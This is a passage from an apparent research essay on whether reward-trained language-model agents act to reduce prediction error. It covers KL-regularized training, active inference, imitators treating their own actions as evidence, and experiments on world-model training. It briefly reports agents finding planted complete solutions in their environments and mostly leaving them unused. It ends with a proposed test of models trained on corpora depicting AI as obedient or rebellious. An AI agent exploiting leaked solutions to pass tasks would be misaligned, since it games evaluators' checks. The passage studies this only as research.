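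Filtering the base model's attempts can produce the same distribution without changing the model. Suppose the base model makes 1,000 attempts at the hallway task and switches the light on in about 100 of them. A filter keeps all of those and keeps each of the other 900 with a probability of e⁻², or 0.135, which leaves about 122. The light goes on in 100 of the 222 remaining attempts, or 45%, as it does after reward training with β at 0.5.

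*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of steps. The proof assumes that the agent can match the target exactly, which it can't do if the outcome depends on chance. Suppose one button always earns 0.5, another earns 1 a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise, and the base model presses each equally often. If finished attempts are filtered by their reward with β at 0.1, 94% of those left used the risky button, and nearly all of those earned 1. An agent that copied those attempts would press the risky button 94% of the time and average only 0.13. Under reward training with the penalty on the agent's own choices, the result depends on each button's average reward instead, so the best agent presses the safe button 98% of the time. Training on reward and updating on success are therefore no longer equivalent once a model uses tools with uncertain results.

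Active inference agents also have a fixed distribution over the outcomes they prefer. Its counterpart in the hallway is the distribution given by exp(r/β) alone, which with β at 0.5 would give "on" a probability of 0.88 and "off" 0.12. The target π\* gives "on" only 0.45 because it also includes the base model's habits. Full active inference models have a separate term for habits too.

*On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020) describes two differences between active inference and control as inference, the framework behind Korbak and colleagues' argument. Active inference writes goals into the agent's model of the world, whereas control as inference adds them as separate variables and leaves the model accurate. Only active inference then includes a reward for expected information gain. A language model trained on reward may still learn to look things up,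 but only because doing so leads to more reward.

The other difference is that an active inference agent consults its preferred outcomes whenever it plans, whereas a trained language model usually has no access to its reward function and has only the tendencies that the reward left in its parameters. If someone reversed the switch, the active inference agent would adapt once it learned of the change. The language model would adapt only if training had also taught it to check results and to prefer one result over the other.

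### One divergence for perception and action

Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, use one quantity for both perception and action. They describe an agent by the actual distribution p of its inputs x and internal variables z, and by a target distribution τ. The target is both the agent's model of the world and a statement of its preferences. The agent minimizes

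D(p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z))

A system can't change its past inputs, so it can reduce the divergence for those inputs only by changing its beliefs, which is perception. It can change future inputs by acting.

Minimizing this divergence differs from minimizing surprisal. If the target probability of "on" is fixed at 0.7, an agent that minimizes surprisal keeps the hallway light on all the time, while one that minimizes the divergence keeps it on 70% of the time, because the divergence is then zero. Hafner and colleagues give this as a difference from active inference, which they say maximizes the probability of inputs instead of matching their distribution to the target.

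Reward training fits the framework if the target is the product of the exponential of the reward, a prior over actions and the environment's own probabilities. The environment's probabilities then appear on both sides of the divergence and cancel. This leaves the expected reward minus a penalty for unusual actions, which is the objective used in reward training for language models, with the base model as the prior. Hafner and colleagues note that such an agent gives up direct control over its preferred inputs. If two situations bring the same reward for the same actions, the objective doesn't favour the more predictable one.

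Hafner and colleagues suggest that agents with flexible enough world models could explore and adapt without any task reward. They report no experiments. They also acknowledge that their framework can describe any settled system if one takes the system's actual behaviour as the target, which raises the problem of triviality again.

### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A model that learned by watching others can make a particular mistake when it starts to act. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues explain it in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one. After watching many rounds, a model correctly learns that the box the expert opens contains the prize.

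Now the model has to choose a box without any information about where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random. That choice then enters its input just as the expert's choices did, so the model treats the choice as proof that the prize is in box 1 and predicts with certainty that it will win, although it wins only half the time.

The mistake comes from conditioning on the action, which means treating it as an observation that carries information about its causes. The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, but the model's choice did not. The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written do(a), which tells the model about the action's effects but not about hidden facts that came before it. In the formula for the model's beliefs about a hidden fact θ, this removes one factor:

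after watching an expert: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

after acting oneself: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

Ortega and colleagues simulated a longer version with five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chose the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator starts out giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best, then tries machine 3. If it treats its choice as evidence, its belief that machine 3 is best jumps to 60% before it has seen any result. If the machine then pays nothing, the belief falls only to 33%, still higher than at the start. An imitator that treats its choice as an intervention would correctly lower its belief from 20% to 8% after the same result.

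In the published runs of 20 rounds each, two of the three imitators that treated their choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine. All three that treated their choices as interventions ended up mostly playing the best one.

To train a model to do this, Ortega and colleagues let it choose an action and then ask the expert what the right action would have been. The model's loss depends on the probability it gave the expert's answer, while its own action stays in the history. Recordings of experts aren't enough, because when the model chooses differently from the expert, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next.

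A language model reads its own words the same way it reads everyone else's. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to delusions of control, in which people can't tell their own actions from outside influences. In Ortega and colleagues' imagined conversation, a fast-food assistant keeps claiming that cheeseburgers are on the menu, however often the customer corrects it. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be small wherever the observations reveal the hidden facts anyway. Reward training should also reduce it, because a model that sticks to its first guess after repeated failures gets less reward.

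This is a failure of prediction, since the imitator's false certainty increases its prediction error. The imitator doesn't move the prize into the box it opened, so it isn't making its prediction come true.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a related failure. Suppose a chess opening wins for experts but loses for beginners, and most players who try it in the data are beginners. A model that has to continue a winning game will avoid the opening, because the opening is associated with losing in the data. Like the Self-AIXI agent that never starts a task it could finish, the model avoids a good action because it predicts bad play afterwards.

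### Whether learning to predict helps agents act

Ordinary reward training doesn't require an agent to predict what its actions will do. Many developers now add separate training for this, expecting agents that predict better to choose better actions. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the benefit comes from the predictions themselves.

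The researchers used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters read a situation and an action, then predicted what it would observe next. In one version of the training, the reward depended on how closely the prediction matched the true next observation. In another, it depended on how closely the prediction matched a real observation from some other moment, so the model learned the wrong consequences. In a third, a coin flip decided the reward. No version rewarded the model for completing a task. Afterwards the researchers gave each model the household tasks, with a list of possible actions at every step.

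| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed in one attempt | Tasks completed at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

The model that learned the wrong consequences predicted far worse than the untrained model but completed three times as many tasks. Learning the right consequences added less than three percentage points to the completion rate in a single attempt. Without the list of actions, the model with the most accurate predictions did worst, completing 53% of tasks at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 71% for the model that learned the wrong consequences and 74% for the model trained on coin flips.

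Much of the improvement seems to have come from reducing unproductive behavior. The untrained model spent 25% of its steps repeating the same cycle of actions, while the coin-flip model spent only 2%. All the trained models also compared possible actions more often before choosing. Very different training signals produced similar gains, as in the experiments that raised or lowered a Qwen model's entropy, so a gain alone is weak evidence of what a model learned. In *ScienceWorld*, a text simulation of science experiments, prediction accuracy was 72% after true training and 10% after mismatched training, yet both models completed fewer than 2% of tasks in a single attempt.

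The choice of what to predict may matter more. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the next observation often leaves out what an agent needs to know. In its method, the agent first lists what it believes about the environment and what it is unsure of. A search finds relevant events in other recorded attempts, and a larger model uses them to write a short explanation, which the agent learns to produce. After training with either this method or next-observation prediction, agents briefly imitated successful attempts and then went through ordinary reward training.

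With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the final success rate on ALFWorld was 74.0% without any prediction training, 76.8% with next-observation training and 83.1% with the new method. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the rates were 59.4%, 67.2% and 73.4%. Before the reward training, however, next-observation training had lowered the smaller model's success rate on ALFWorld from 12.0% to 3.1%. The new method's advantage may come partly from the larger model that wrote the explanations, which could have passed on its own knowledge through them.

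*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) takes a more favourable view of plain prediction. In that study, training raised the accuracy of a model's predictions about command-line tasks from 69.9% to 78.3%, and the model also got better at the tasks. In one example, the model correctly predicted that a change to a mail server's settings would fail, and chose a different fix. This is good evidence that agents can use predictions while planning. But Che and colleagues' models also improved at tasks after training, even when their predictions got worse, so a rise in both measures doesn't show that one caused the other. However, Che and colleagues also cite a Rubik's cube study in which models that represented the cube more accurately gained more from later reward training.

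In all these experiments, the instructions told each agent what to do, and the researchers counted how often it succeeded. An agent that foresees what the microwave will do can heat an apple more reliably, but that foresight gives it no reason to want to heat one. The experiments therefore measure skill and can't show whether learning to predict creates a drive to act.

### Whether tuned models seek predictable situations

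If reducing prediction error motivated these agents, they should prefer predictable situations even when those bring no extra reward. There is little evidence for or against this. Researchers have mostly measured how predictable a model's own text is, which doesn't show whether the model prefers predictable situations.

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base models with versions trained on human feedback, using the Llama 2 and OLMo families. The tuned models were worse at predicting other people's text, even after further training on it, but better at predicting their own. When a tuned model continued its own text, it gave its most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for a base model. A tuned model's answers to the same question also shared long passages, with the most common sequence of ten words or word pieces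 appearing in 60 out of 100 answers on average.

Li and colleagues suggest that an agent has to make its future actions predictable to itself to carry out a long plan. This is plausible, and arithmetic supports it. An agent completes a 20-step task 12% of the time if each step works 90% of the time, and 82% of the time if each step works 99% of the time. Training on success would therefore favour agents that stay in situations they can predict. But this preference would come from the reward, and an agent would lose it in a task that rewarded risk-taking more.

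The formula for reward training also shows how a model can become more predictable without aiming to. In the hallway example, the entropy of the model's choice starts at 0.33 nats. It falls to 0.004 when β is 0.1 but rises to 0.69 when β is 0.5, because the two choices become almost equally likely. Whether training makes a model more predictable depends on the rewards, the penalty and the model's initial probabilities.

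Some of the narrowing comes from the base model. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of tokens a model chooses between at each step. Tuning cut this number by a factor of two to five overall, and from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of some answers. But the number also tends to fall as base models write. Starting a base model with a typical assistant's opening, such as "Sure", narrowed its choices in a similar way, and unexpected text in the input widened them again.

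The closest evidence about the outside world comes from Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*. They put complete, deliberately obvious solutions in the environments of language model agents. In command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in about 80% of attempts but used it in only 37 to 50%. In 98% of attempts at a set of everyday app tasks, one model read that a command would return the full solution, but it ran that command in only 0.5% of attempts.

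An agent that avoided surprises might behave like this, but so might one that followed routines from its training. Engländer and colleagues found that agents were less likely to use the solutions when given an extra editing tool, and more likely to use them when given more time to reason. Both results fit the routine explanation better. Some agents may also have avoided what looked like a leaked answer. The experiment did not let agents choose between a predictable and an unpredictable situation. A direct test would give an agent two equally rewarding places to work, one much more predictable than the other, and swap their names and positions between trials.

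### What drives current agents

On one reading, current agents get their skills from learning to predict and their goals from reward. On another, they are still predictors that continue the text as they predict an assistant would, and reward training has only changed those predictions.

The formula gives the second reading some support, because when two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model. A reward for solving the task doesn't distinguish between most ways of solving it, so an agent can get much of its wording, planning and character from the people and stories in its corpus.

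The penalty contains a fixed expectation of the kind that the agents in the dark room needed. Part of it rewards text to which the base model gives a high probability, and the model in training can't change the base model, which is frozen. But the rest of the penalty rewards variety. Without any other reward, the model does best by matching the base model's frequencies, which doesn't minimize surprisal. The penalty also applies to the model's own text, so it gives the model no reason to make the world predictable.

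Korbak and colleagues argue that this training succeeds because of divergence minimization, not reward. Reward without the penalty makes models degenerate, they say, while other methods that match a target distribution work well without maximizing reward. Their argument shows that matching a distribution is better than maximizing reward, but not that preferences are unnecessary, because those other methods also need a target that specifies what people want. Training the base model only to minimize divergence from itself would leave it unchanged.

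Reward determines which of the available behaviours an agent favours. With β at 0.5, a reward for switching the hallway light on raises the probability of that action from 10% to 45%, and the same reward for leaving it alone lowers it to 1.5%. The base model and its predictions are identical in both cases. Che and colleagues' results also fit badly with the idea that better prediction drives action, since their agents could act much better even when they predicted much worse.

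The two readings are compatible if reward selects among behaviours the system learned through prediction. Neither includes a drive to reduce prediction error. An agent that continues a story about a helpful assistant is sampling from its predictions, and an agent that pursues a reward would accept more prediction error to get it. Kulveit and colleagues count training on human feedback as a minimal way to close the loop between action and perception, but that training rewards answers people like, not low prediction error.

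The readings do differ about situations that the rewards never covered. Developers could give the same reward training to two base models, one trained on a corpus that portrays AI agents as obedient and the other on a corpus that portrays them as rebellious, and then test both in unfamiliar situations. If the corpus still determines behavior that the rewards didn't shape, the two agents should act differently in those situations, even if they earned identical rewards in training.
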